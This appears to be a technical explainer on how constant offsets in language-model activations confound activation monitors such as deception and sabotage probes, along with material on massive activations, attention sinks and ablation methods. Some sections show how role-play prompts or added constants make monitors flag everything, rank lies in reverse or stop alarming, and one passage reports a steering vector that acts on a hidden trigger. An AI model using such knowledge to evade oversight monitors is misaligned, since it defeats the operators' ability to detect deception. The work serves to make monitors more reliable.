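# Constant Offsets and Input-Specific Information in the Monitoring of Model Internals

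## What a constant contribution is and what an input-specific one is

An activation monitor is a classifier that runs on the internal numbers, or activations, of a language model in use. It scores each message and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Developers build these monitors to catch deception, sabotage and other behaviour that the model's text may not reveal. Every activation has a part that changes with the input and a part that stays roughly the same. Both parts contribute to the score and can affect what the model does next, but only the changing part can distinguish one input from another.

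Suppose a chat service runs a deception monitor, and a user asks the model to play a medieval physician. From then on, the monitor's score stays above the threshold. The score is as high when the physician correctly remarks that the patient is sweating as when the physician blames a fever on bad air. A likely explanation is that playing a role shifts the activations by about the same amount each time, and that this shift alone is enough to trigger the alarm. An operator who sees only the alarms would instead conclude that the model lies in every message.

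von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for something close to this. They asked three models factual questions, once under the default assistant prompt and once under one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. Every false answer then followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could sort them perfectly without registering anything about the answers. Once the team put true and false answers after the same persona prompt, many of the probes failed.

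### Components, probes and added vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and usually an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP adds its output to the sum. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can read and replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single direction in activation space. Because the contributions add up, we can write a(x) for what one component adds on input x and study that vector separately.

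A linear probe scores an activation h as w·h + b. The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, and b, usually called the bias, is a single number added to every score. Training a probe means finding w and b from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying the middle layers of neural networks.

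Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (a lie, say) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 4 to every score leaves it unchanged. A change of context can change both the level of the scores and their order. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), moving a confidence score from a bare context to a slot after the word "Guess:" raised its mean from 0.149 to 0.732 and its average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. A uniform rise in the scores could not have increased AUROC, so the new context must also have reordered the answers.

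A monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC is calculated without one. The monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that reach the threshold, its true-positive rate is the share of harmful ones that do, and the pair is its operating point. A probe with a good AUROC can still have a poor operating point. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, includes a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples, whereas the performance of a monitor with a low false-positive rate depends on how the positives compare with the few highest-scoring negatives. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage probes, therefore compares its monitors at a fixed false-positive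 rate of 1%.

A steering vector is a fixed vector v that an experimenter adds to the activations, turning h into h + v, to change a model's behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that one can get such a vector by subtracting the activations on one dataset from those on another, or learn it by gradient descent. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the fine-tuning method of the same name, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them, so that a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a layer input u, this adds BAu to the layer's output. In the simplest case, rank one, BAu equals b(a·u) for two trained vectors a and b, so the direction b is the same for every input but the amount a·u varies. A steering vector is constant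 by construction, but whether a LoRA addition is nearly constant in practice has to be measured.

### Offset and variation

Choose a set of inputs, the reference distribution D, and let m be the average of a(x) over D. Then for every input

a(x) = m + (a(x) − m).

The average m is the component's offset, and the bracket is its variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, gives the same split for one head at one token position. The split is an identity, so it holds for every component and does not by itself show which part matters. A component has a bias-like role when it matters through its offset, so that a fixed vector could replace its output with little loss. It has an information-carrying role when later layers use the variation. Experimenters determine a component's role by ablation, which means replacing its output and observing what changes.

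Suppose a component writes two numbers, the first reflecting whether the model is playing a role and the second whether its reply is false. In role-play, the component writes (5, −0.5) for an honest reply and (5, 0.5) for a false one. If D is an equal mix of these, the offset is (5, 0), and the variation is (0, −0.5) for an honest reply and (0, 0.5) for a false one.

Now apply a probe. By the split above,

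w·a(x) + b = w·(a(x) − m) + (w·m + b),

so the offset enters the score exactly as b does, as a fixed amount on every message. With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, each role-play message starts at 5 and the reply moves it by half a point either way, to 4.5 or 5.5. An operator who has set the threshold at 3 gets an alarm every time. The probe does rank the false reply higher, but the threshold is in the wrong place for this conversation.

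### Constant relative to which inputs?

The offset in the example came from role-play alone. D could also include ordinary assistant conversations, in which the component writes (1, −0.5) for honest replies and (1, 0.5) for false ones. If all four cases are equally common, the offset becomes (3, 0). The role coordinate, which was constant within role-play, is then by far the largest source of variation.

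The same applies to system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. If D covers a single deployment, the system prompt never changes, so whatever effect it has on the activations on every message is part of the offset. If D instead pools traffic from a hundred deployments, the same effect becomes informative because it can reveal which deployment a message came from, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

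Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this can matter. Noël computed directions for "evaluation awareness" by subtracting the mean activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the mean on prompts that announce a test. Wrapping identical task text in six test framings and six ordinary ones gave 36 directions per model. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means that they point the same way), compared with 0.3749 for directions from different pairs. Of the variance in direction, 27.3% was common to all framings, 39.9% was specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary one. A researcher with a single pair of framings would have found the direction almost perfectly stable and could not have seen that most of it came from the wording. Noël acknowledges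 that the exact shares depend on the framings used.

So a claim that an effect is constant must specify D, which can be hard to choose. *Thinking Sparks!* recommends a reference set that matches the inputs in token position and prompt template, but reports that such a set is hard to build for open-ended mathematics, where prompts vary in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. A routine preprocessing step can also set D implicitly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) subtracts from each deception score the probe's median score on Alpaca, a control dataset. A score of zero is then typical for Alpaca, but may not be typical for the traffic a monitor is used on.

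### Within a context and between contexts

When the inputs fall into contexts (personas, system prompts, deployments), it helps to split the variation once more. Write m_c for the mean within context c. Then

a(x) = m + (m_c − m) + (a(x) − m_c).

The middle term is the shift that the whole context shares, and the last term is what distinguishes inputs inside it. For the four cases, with m = (3, 0):

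| Context and reply | a(x) | Context shift m_c − m | Within-context part a(x) − m_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, honest | (1, −0.5) | (−2, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| Assistant, false | (1, 0.5) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Role-play, honest | (5, −0.5) | (2, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| Role-play, false | (5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

Total variance splits the same way, into the average variance within contexts and the variance of the context means. In the example, summed over both coordinates, the variance within contexts is 0.25 and the variance between them is 4, so about 94% of the total is unrelated to whether a reply is true.

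This share has no single value in real models because it depends on what counts as a context. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped hidden states by the next token and found 79–91% of the variance within the groups for most models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) grouped them by task and current token, which together accounted for most of the variance late in a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

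AUROC splits too. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sorts the positive–negative pairs by whether both members share a context, and obtains

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-context AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-context AUROC),

where λ is the fraction of pairs that share one. If a score depends on the context alone, every within-context pair is a tie and the within-context AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the evaluation never has a positive and a negative from the same context, λ is zero, and even a perfect pooled AUROC gives no evidence that the probe registers anything beyond the context.

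Three probes on the toy component show how severe this problem can be. "Separate prompts" compares false role-play replies with honest assistant replies, and "same prompt" compares the two role-play replies with each other.

| Weights w | Score, role-play honest | Score, role-play false | AUROC, separate prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
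| (1, −1) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |

All three look perfect when the prompts differ. With a threshold of 3, all three also flag every role-play message and no assistant message. But only one ranks the replies correctly. Another is unaffected by the replies, and the third ranks them in reverse order.

Von Klinski and colleagues' results on Llama 3.3 70B fit this pattern. A probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from an AUROC of 0.862 with separate prompts to 0.438 with a shared one. Another probe, applied after the model is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. If the probes had detected only a persona shift, they would have scored 0.5 with the shared prompt. Both scored lower, so they tended to rank true answers as more suspicious than false ones. The team's explanation is that the probes partly track compliance with instructions, and under a flat-earth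 prompt the false answer is the compliant one.

The same confusion occurs in work unrelated to deception. Several studies have used a model's early activations to predict whether its solution to a maths problem will be correct. Bulut reconstructed one such probe, which uses the first four tokens, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496, which is chance level, among attempts at the same problem. The probe had apparently picked up how hard the problem was. An estimate of difficulty that ignored the text of the attempt reached 0.873 on 192,000 generations.

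Sometimes the quantity of interest is the within-context part. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) subtracts each problem's mean activation before fitting a probe for correctness, and compares passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem. A pooled score can conceal a weak correlation at the level of individual prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe reliably separated test prompts from deployment prompts, but across four reasoning models, its prompt-by-prompt correlation with a judge's rating of whether the model voiced awareness of being evaluated never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value.

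### Information, size and effect

A constant offset carries no information about the input, but later computation can still depend on it. Suppose that a later unit computes max(0, c + s − 4), where one component always supplies c = 5 and another supplies a signal s of −0.5 or 0.5. The unit's output is then 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the signal. Without the constant, the output is 0 in both cases and the information from the signal is lost. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the simpler example of a head that always adds 100. Setting that head's output to zero could badly damage the model, even though the output never depends on the input.

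The value of the constant that later layers receive also matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced components of the small model GPT-2 with fixed values on a name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero. New constants can also improve a model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only added vectors and came close to full fine-tuning on most combinations of model and mathematics dataset. LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. A component's importance is therefore poor evidence that it carries input-specific information. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, similarly criticize single importance scores for mixing the content a component transports with the damage its removal causes. They treat the role as a property of the component, task and inputs together,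 not as a permanent label.

A coordinate with little variance can also be informative. In the toy component, the honesty coordinate has 6% of the variance and all of the information about honesty. If its values were a hundred times smaller and the probe's weight on it a hundred times larger, every score would stay the same. A probe is limited by the size of the signal relative to the noise in the same direction, and shrinking both equally leaves that ratio unchanged. But a method that looks for the directions of greatest variance would pick the role coordinate first. Real hidden states contain a few coordinates with unusually large means and variances. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that these few do not dominate the analysis. The model's later layers make no such correction, so a signal that a probe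 can recover may still be too faint for the model to use.

Adding a constant to an activation changes a linear probe's score by a fixed amount, but most of a transformer is not linear, so the constant's effect there can vary with the input. For example, if a unit computes max(0, z), adding 2 to its input raises the output by 0 when z = −3, by 1 when z = −1 and by 2 when z = 1. Normalisation can also make the effect vary, because many transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer. If the toy vector were the whole stream, dividing (1, 0.5) by its length would leave an honesty coordinate of about 0.45, and dividing (5, 0.5) by its length would leave about 0.10. The role-play shift would therefore cut the honesty signal by more than a factor of four, even though it points in a different direction.

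Adding a constant vector v to the stream can have an input-specific effect through attention. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector at the current position with a key vector k at each earlier position, and draws more from the positions where the product is large. Adding v changes the query by a fixed amount W_Q v, where W_Q is the head's query matrix. This changes each dot product by (W_Q v)·k, which depends on the tokens in the text. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector, always added at the last token, to make the model Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. With the vector added, the model chose correctly on almost all unseen examples of the kind used in training. When they restored the original queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working, which fits this mechanism, though they call the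 evidence preliminary.

### What to ask of a monitor, a probe or a steering experiment

Someone running a monitor needs to know how much of a high score comes from the message and how much from a shift shared by every message in the deployment, because the remedy depends on the source. Subtracting the role-play mean fixes the toy probe with weights (1, 1), whose scores become −0.5 and 0.5. It doesn't help the probe with weights (1, 0), which would then score every reply at zero.

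A deception probe needs to be tested on whether it separates honest from false replies after the same prompt. Many training sets can't be used for this because their labels record the instruction rather than whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common. The agreement rate is ½((1 − p) + q), where p is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and q the rate under the deceptive one. If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on 94% of examples, so a probe that detects only the instruction will appear to be very good at detecting lies.

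If steering a model by adding a fixed vector makes it more honest or more reckless, the vector's direction can influence the model's behaviour. But the change in behaviour alone does not show whether the model ordinarily uses that direction to carry information that varies from one input to the next.

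## Measuring the constant part of a model's activations

Estimating an offset takes little more than averaging activations over the reference distribution. Deciding which activations to average together is harder, because a constant that dominates at one layer or token position may be absent at the next.

### The procedure

The sample should resemble the traffic in question, down to the chat template and any marker that the software inserts at the start of a text. Each layer then gets its own averages. Let h(c,t) be the residual-stream vector at position t of text c. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split it as

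h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

Here μ is the average activation over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over text c minus μ. The last term is the remainder. For a probe that always reads position t, the offset is μ + pos(t). A system prompt's context shift is the average of ctx(c) over all texts that share that prompt.

The next step is to compare the mean with the spread around it. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, use the ratio

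R = ‖μ‖ / √(average of ‖h‖²).

The average squared length equals ‖μ‖² plus the total variance. R therefore lies between 0 and 1, and R² is the share of the average squared length that comes from the mean. The toy component from the previous section has an R of 0.995 on role-play alone and 0.82 on the equal mix of role-play and ordinary conversations.

A small R can arise by chance. Even if the true mean is zero, the average of n independent vectors gives an R of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for n = 100. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so it is safer to set n to the number of texts than to the number of tokens.

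The last step is to repeat the measurement on a second distribution and see how far the mean moves. This distance should be compared with the spread, and with the distance between the means of two random halves of the first sample, which gives the sampling error. In the toy component, the mean moves by 4 between assistant conversations and role-play, while the spread within each is 0.5, so the offset depends on the context.

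Song and Zhong repeated their measurements on several datasets. In Llama 2, the size of the position part relative to the centred activations averaged 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on code from GitHub. In the older GPT-2, it was 0.84 on web text. These ratios don't show whether the direction also changed, but the differences in size are reason enough to re-measure an offset taken from prose before applying it to code.

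Offsets also change during training. Cao and colleagues tracked R in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, because they wanted to train with 4-bit numbers, where a few large values use up the available range. R generally rose during training. Among the largest 0.1% of entries in a deep layer, the mean's typical share of the squared value grew from almost nothing to about 95%. Nearly all tokens' activations pointed partly in the mean direction, so a few unusual tokens cannot explain the result. Subtracting the mean before rounding reduced the extra loss from 4-bit training from 2.70% to 1.19%.

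### Why the first token needs its own average

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token's activations depend only on which token it is. If every input starts with the same beginning-of-sequence marker, the activations at that position are identical across inputs at each layer, so finding a constant there is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

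Including the first token can also make the average unrepresentative of the other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, one coordinate of the residual stream has a mean of about 2,557 at the first token, whereas the median magnitude across coordinates is about 0.2. If that coordinate is near zero at the other 99 positions of a 100-token text, its average over all positions is about 26, which is far from its actual value at every position.

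R is also misleading when the first token's vector is far longer than the rest. The pooled R then falls to about 1/√T for texts of T tokens, or 0.1 for 100 tokens, even if the vector at each position hardly varies between texts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) derives the related result that one direction comes to dominate the whole matrix of activations as the first token's vector grows relative to the others. A researcher looking for the main directions of variation would then find the direction of the first token's vector.

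### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest known case of a large constant in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an entry as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, such entries occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A short text therefore has at most four of them among about 40,000 entries.

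The values of the largest entries barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the two largest entries in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean's magnitude. By contrast, an entry of median size in the 7B model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

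Although the spread is small relative to the mean, later layers could still be using that variation, since a standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary entry. To test this, Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, and in a separate run set them to their means. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on three datasets.

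| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, original | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 |
| LLaMA2-13B, original | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 |

Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests showed the same pattern. In the 7B model, it fell from 68.95% to 36.75% when the entries were set to zero, but stayed at 68.94% when they were set to their means. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did not hurt performance.

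Zeroing removes both the mean and the variation, so the collapse shows that the model depends on these entries but not why. Setting them to their mean removes only the variation, and the model then works as before. A fixed vector can therefore replace them, which is what it means for them to act like a bias. The mean test alone would not have shown that the model uses these entries, because replacing an unused component with its mean is also harmless. The means came from a fourth dataset, RedPajama, so the experiment also tested whether the constant carries over to other text.

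### Attention sinks

What would a model do with a huge constant at the first token? Much of the answer lies in how attention weights work. A head assigns a score s_j to each position j that it can attend to, and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

An attention head's output is the sum of p_j·v_j, where p_j is the weight on position j and the value vector v_j is what that position contributes. The weights always sum to one, and lowering every score by the same amount does not change them, so a head cannot be switched off by scoring all positions low. But if one position, called an attention sink, has a value vector with little effect, the head can put the unwanted weight there. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes this as an influential view, in which sinks let a head perform a "no-op".

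Massive activations make the first token suitable for this. At a token with massive activations, the normalisation before attention leaves a few large coordinates and almost nothing else. The result is nearly the same whatever the token was, and so are the key and value the head computes from it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token's keys and values in LLaMA3-8B have unusually small norms. The token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens.

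Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens. Within a layer, the sink part was almost identical at every later position and very similar across prompts. It works like a constant that the model adds to the attention output.

However, the sink's contribution can vary even though its value vector is constant, because its attention weight depends on the input. Suppose the sink scores 8 and 99 other tokens score 0. The sink then gets 97% of the weight. If one of those tokens is relevant and scores 10 instead, that token gets 88% and the sink gets 12%.

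Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found evidence that this variable weight is useful. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra gate that can turn down each head's output. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4% when the gate was computed from the current activations, but only to 41.3% when the gate ignored the input. The vector at the sink may therefore be constant while the amount of attention it receives carries information, so a constant vector is not enough reason to call the whole head bias-like.

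### Models with explicit attention biases

If models build these constants because the architecture lacks them, supplying the constants should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head an extra learned key and value that don't depend on the input. They trained a standard GPT-2, a GPT-2 with a learned sink token, and a GPT-2 with these explicit biases. All three performed equally well on held-out text, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations.

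Gu and colleagues used models of about 60 million parameters to separate the effect of the key from that of the value. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 18.18% |
| Learned key and value | 0.04% |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.00% |
| Learned value only | 17.53% |

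A key with a value of zero removed the sinks from the first token, even though it contributes nothing to the output. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero with a fixed vector with a large norm, the sink moved back to the first token. These models apparently lacked a place for spare attention, and a constant output did not provide one. Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function whose weights need not sum to one, and both the sinks and the massive activations disappeared. The sinks returned when they made the sigmoid weights sum to one.

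The remedy has not worked in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, confirmed that explicit biases reduce massive activations in GPT-2, although the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the biases did not reduce the largest activation, which was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the added key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the beginning-of-sequence marker. Gu and colleagues' models also followed the LLaMA design, but they were much smaller, trained on less data and evaluated without that marker. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

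### Which models depart from the pattern

Sun and colleagues ran the zero-and-mean experiment on only two language models. Owen and colleagues extended it to many more, calculating separate means for the first token and for later tokens. The perplexities below are for WikiText.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
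| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean works well in all six models, but the effect of setting them to zero ranges from catastrophic to almost nothing. Zeroing them raised perplexity by at most 0.15 on any dataset in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, so a value can be very large and nearly constant without the model depending on it much. OLMo-2 had no massive activations.

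Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models the intervention would damage. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models where the values appear suddenly in early layers and then stay level. This may be because models that build the values up over many layers can restore most of what a single early intervention removes. If so, the test understates how much those models rely on the constant.

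The measurement also depends on the inputs. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models show massive activations only when the text starts with the beginning-of-sequence marker, so leaving it out would give measurements that don't match the model in use. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Gu and colleagues showed that when a text consists of one repeated token, every position in a LLaMA model has the same massive activations and the attention sink disappears.

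### How the values arise

In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations appear at full size in the second layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to that layer's MLP, which multiplies two projections of its input together. For the affected tokens, the MLP's output in coordinate k is approximately

λ_k (s·h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ_k is very large. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. Because s is shared, the coordinates spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The residual stream then carries the values through the middle layers until an MLP near the end adds their approximate negatives.

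The first token aligns with s because it attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In all seven models the team examined, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the same event in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. That model has no beginning-of-sequence marker, so the first token differs between texts. Before layer 7, the first token's activation is of ordinary size. In layer 7, the normalisation step amplifies it along certain coordinates and the MLP amplifies it much further, after which its direction is almost the same for every input. In some Qwen2.5 models the amplification takes two MLPs, and in Phi-2 and OPT the values accumulate gradually across layers.

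Massive activations are one way to create an attention sink, but models trained without them form sinks in another way. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained a model with normalisation replaced by a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are a consequence of the collapse in the first token's activations, more than of softmax, but retraining experiments like this one make that hard to accept as a general account.

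### What a large constant does to a probe

The normalisation in most of these models is RMSNorm. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain g_i:

y_i = g_i·x_i / rms(x), with rms(x) = √(average of x_i²).

At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the two massive values alone bring rms(x) to about 46. Ignoring the gain, normalization then reduces an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. If the other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4, the same coordinate would become 0.5 without the massive values. In that case, the two constants shrink every other coordinate at that token more than a hundredfold. Zeroing them removes this shrinkage, so perplexity may worsen partly because all the other coordinates grow, and not only because the constant is missing.

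After RMSNorm, the massive values become about 55 and −32. Doubling both beforehand would hardly change these results, since no normalized coordinate can exceed √4096 = 64. The exact size of the original values may matter more during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that RMSNorm also scales gradients by 1/rms(x), so a large vector at the sink weakens the training signal that accumulates there.

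A probe trained on raw activations takes x as input, rather than the y that the next layer receives. This matters most if the probe averages over all the tokens in a text. A coordinate worth 2,557 at the first token adds about 51 to the average of a 50-token text but only about 5 to that of a 500-token text, so the average encodes the text's length. If the deceptive replies in the training set are longer than the honest ones, the probe can separate them by length alone. Leaving out the first token, and any other token with massive activations, prevents this.

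Training also favours large coordinates, because most training methods penalise large weights and a coordinate with values in the thousands needs only a tiny weight to change the score. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects this, but subtracting the mean does not, because it leaves the amount of variation unchanged.

A monitor that reads y instead of x avoids the largest values, but an offset in any direction can then shrink its signal, as the role-play shift did in the toy component. If a new system prompt adds a constant at right angles to w that doubles rms(x), scores of 1 and −1 on the normalised vector become 0.5 and −0.5. The scores keep their order, but a monitor with its threshold at 0.8 stops raising alarms.

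## Testing a component's role by replacing its output

Experimenters replace a component's output and measure how much the prediction changes, because measuring the output alone does not show whether later layers use its offset, its variation or neither. Massive activations gave a clear result, since replacing them with their mean caused almost no loss in performance. Most components give less clear results, and the role a component appears to have can depend on the replacement used.

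### Five replacements

Zero ablation replaces the component's output a(x) with the zero vector. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, this is the same as removing the component, including both its constant offset and its input-specific variation.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with the offset m, so it removes only the variation. This is equivalent to deleting the component and adding a bias term to the residual stream, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*.

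Resample ablation replaces the component's output on x with a(x′), its output on another input x′ drawn at random from the reference distribution. This keeps the constant offset but swaps the variation specific to x for variation specific to x′.

Counterfactual ablation also replaces the component's output with its output on another input, but the experimenter writes that input to match x in everything except the fact under study. For example, the model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". A common counterfactual changes the names and keeps the rest of the sentence, so the replacement preserves the information that the two prompts share.

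Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant vector that least harms the model's performance. They find this vector by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output. The replacement removes the output's variation across inputs and may also change its constant offset.

The toy component from the first section shows how much these choices differ. It outputs one number for role-play and one for honesty, giving (5, 0.5) on a false reply in role-play.

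| Replacement | Vector put in place of (5, 0.5) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Removes everything |
| Mean over all four cases | (3, 0) | Removes role and honesty information |
| Mean over role-play only | (5, 0) | Removes honesty information |
| Resample, drawing an honest assistant reply | (1, −0.5) | Inserts the wrong role and the wrong honesty value |
| Counterfactual, an honest role-play reply | (5, −0.5) | Inserts the wrong honesty value |

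The table omits the optimal constant because it depends on what later layers do with the output. To learn whether the model uses the honesty coordinate, an experimenter should replace the output with the role-play mean or the counterfactual. Using the mean over all four cases would move the role coordinate from 5 to 3, so any damage might come from that change.

Experimenters usually compute a separate mean for each token position. If prompts differ in length, the last position of the longest prompt has only one example, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the late positions. Swaps require the two prompts to line up token by token. If one prompt contains "Paris is a city" and the other "Paris is not a city", the "not" shifts every later word by one position, and the swap puts the output for one word in the place of another. An honest and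 a deceptive reply usually differ in most of their words, so good counterfactual pairs will be hard to build for deception monitors.

### Deleted information and inserted misinformation

Replacing an output can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. In spoofing, the replacement gives later layers wrong information, so they may process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

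Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Deleting the component's information should leave the classifier undecided, with a probability of 0.5 on each label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite. Both replacements remove the information about the true input, but the second also adds misinformation, which accounts for the whole difference.

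Optimal ablation keeps this second kind of damage as small as a constant can. Let g(c) be the expected loss, measured against the original model's own predictions, when the constant c replaces the component's output. The optimal constant a\* minimises g. Any other replacement that is independent of the input, whether constant or random, has an expected loss equal to the average of g(c) over the values it can take, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. The rise in loss that a\* causes, called the optimal loss gap, is therefore no larger than the gap from zero, mean or resample ablation on the same inputs. Since a\* also removes all information about the input, any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

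The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement output depends on the input and can preserve useful information about it. The proof also assumes that gradient descent finds the best constant. If gradient descent stops before then, the measured gap is too large.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion prompts described above. Researchers call this task indirect-object identification.

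| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

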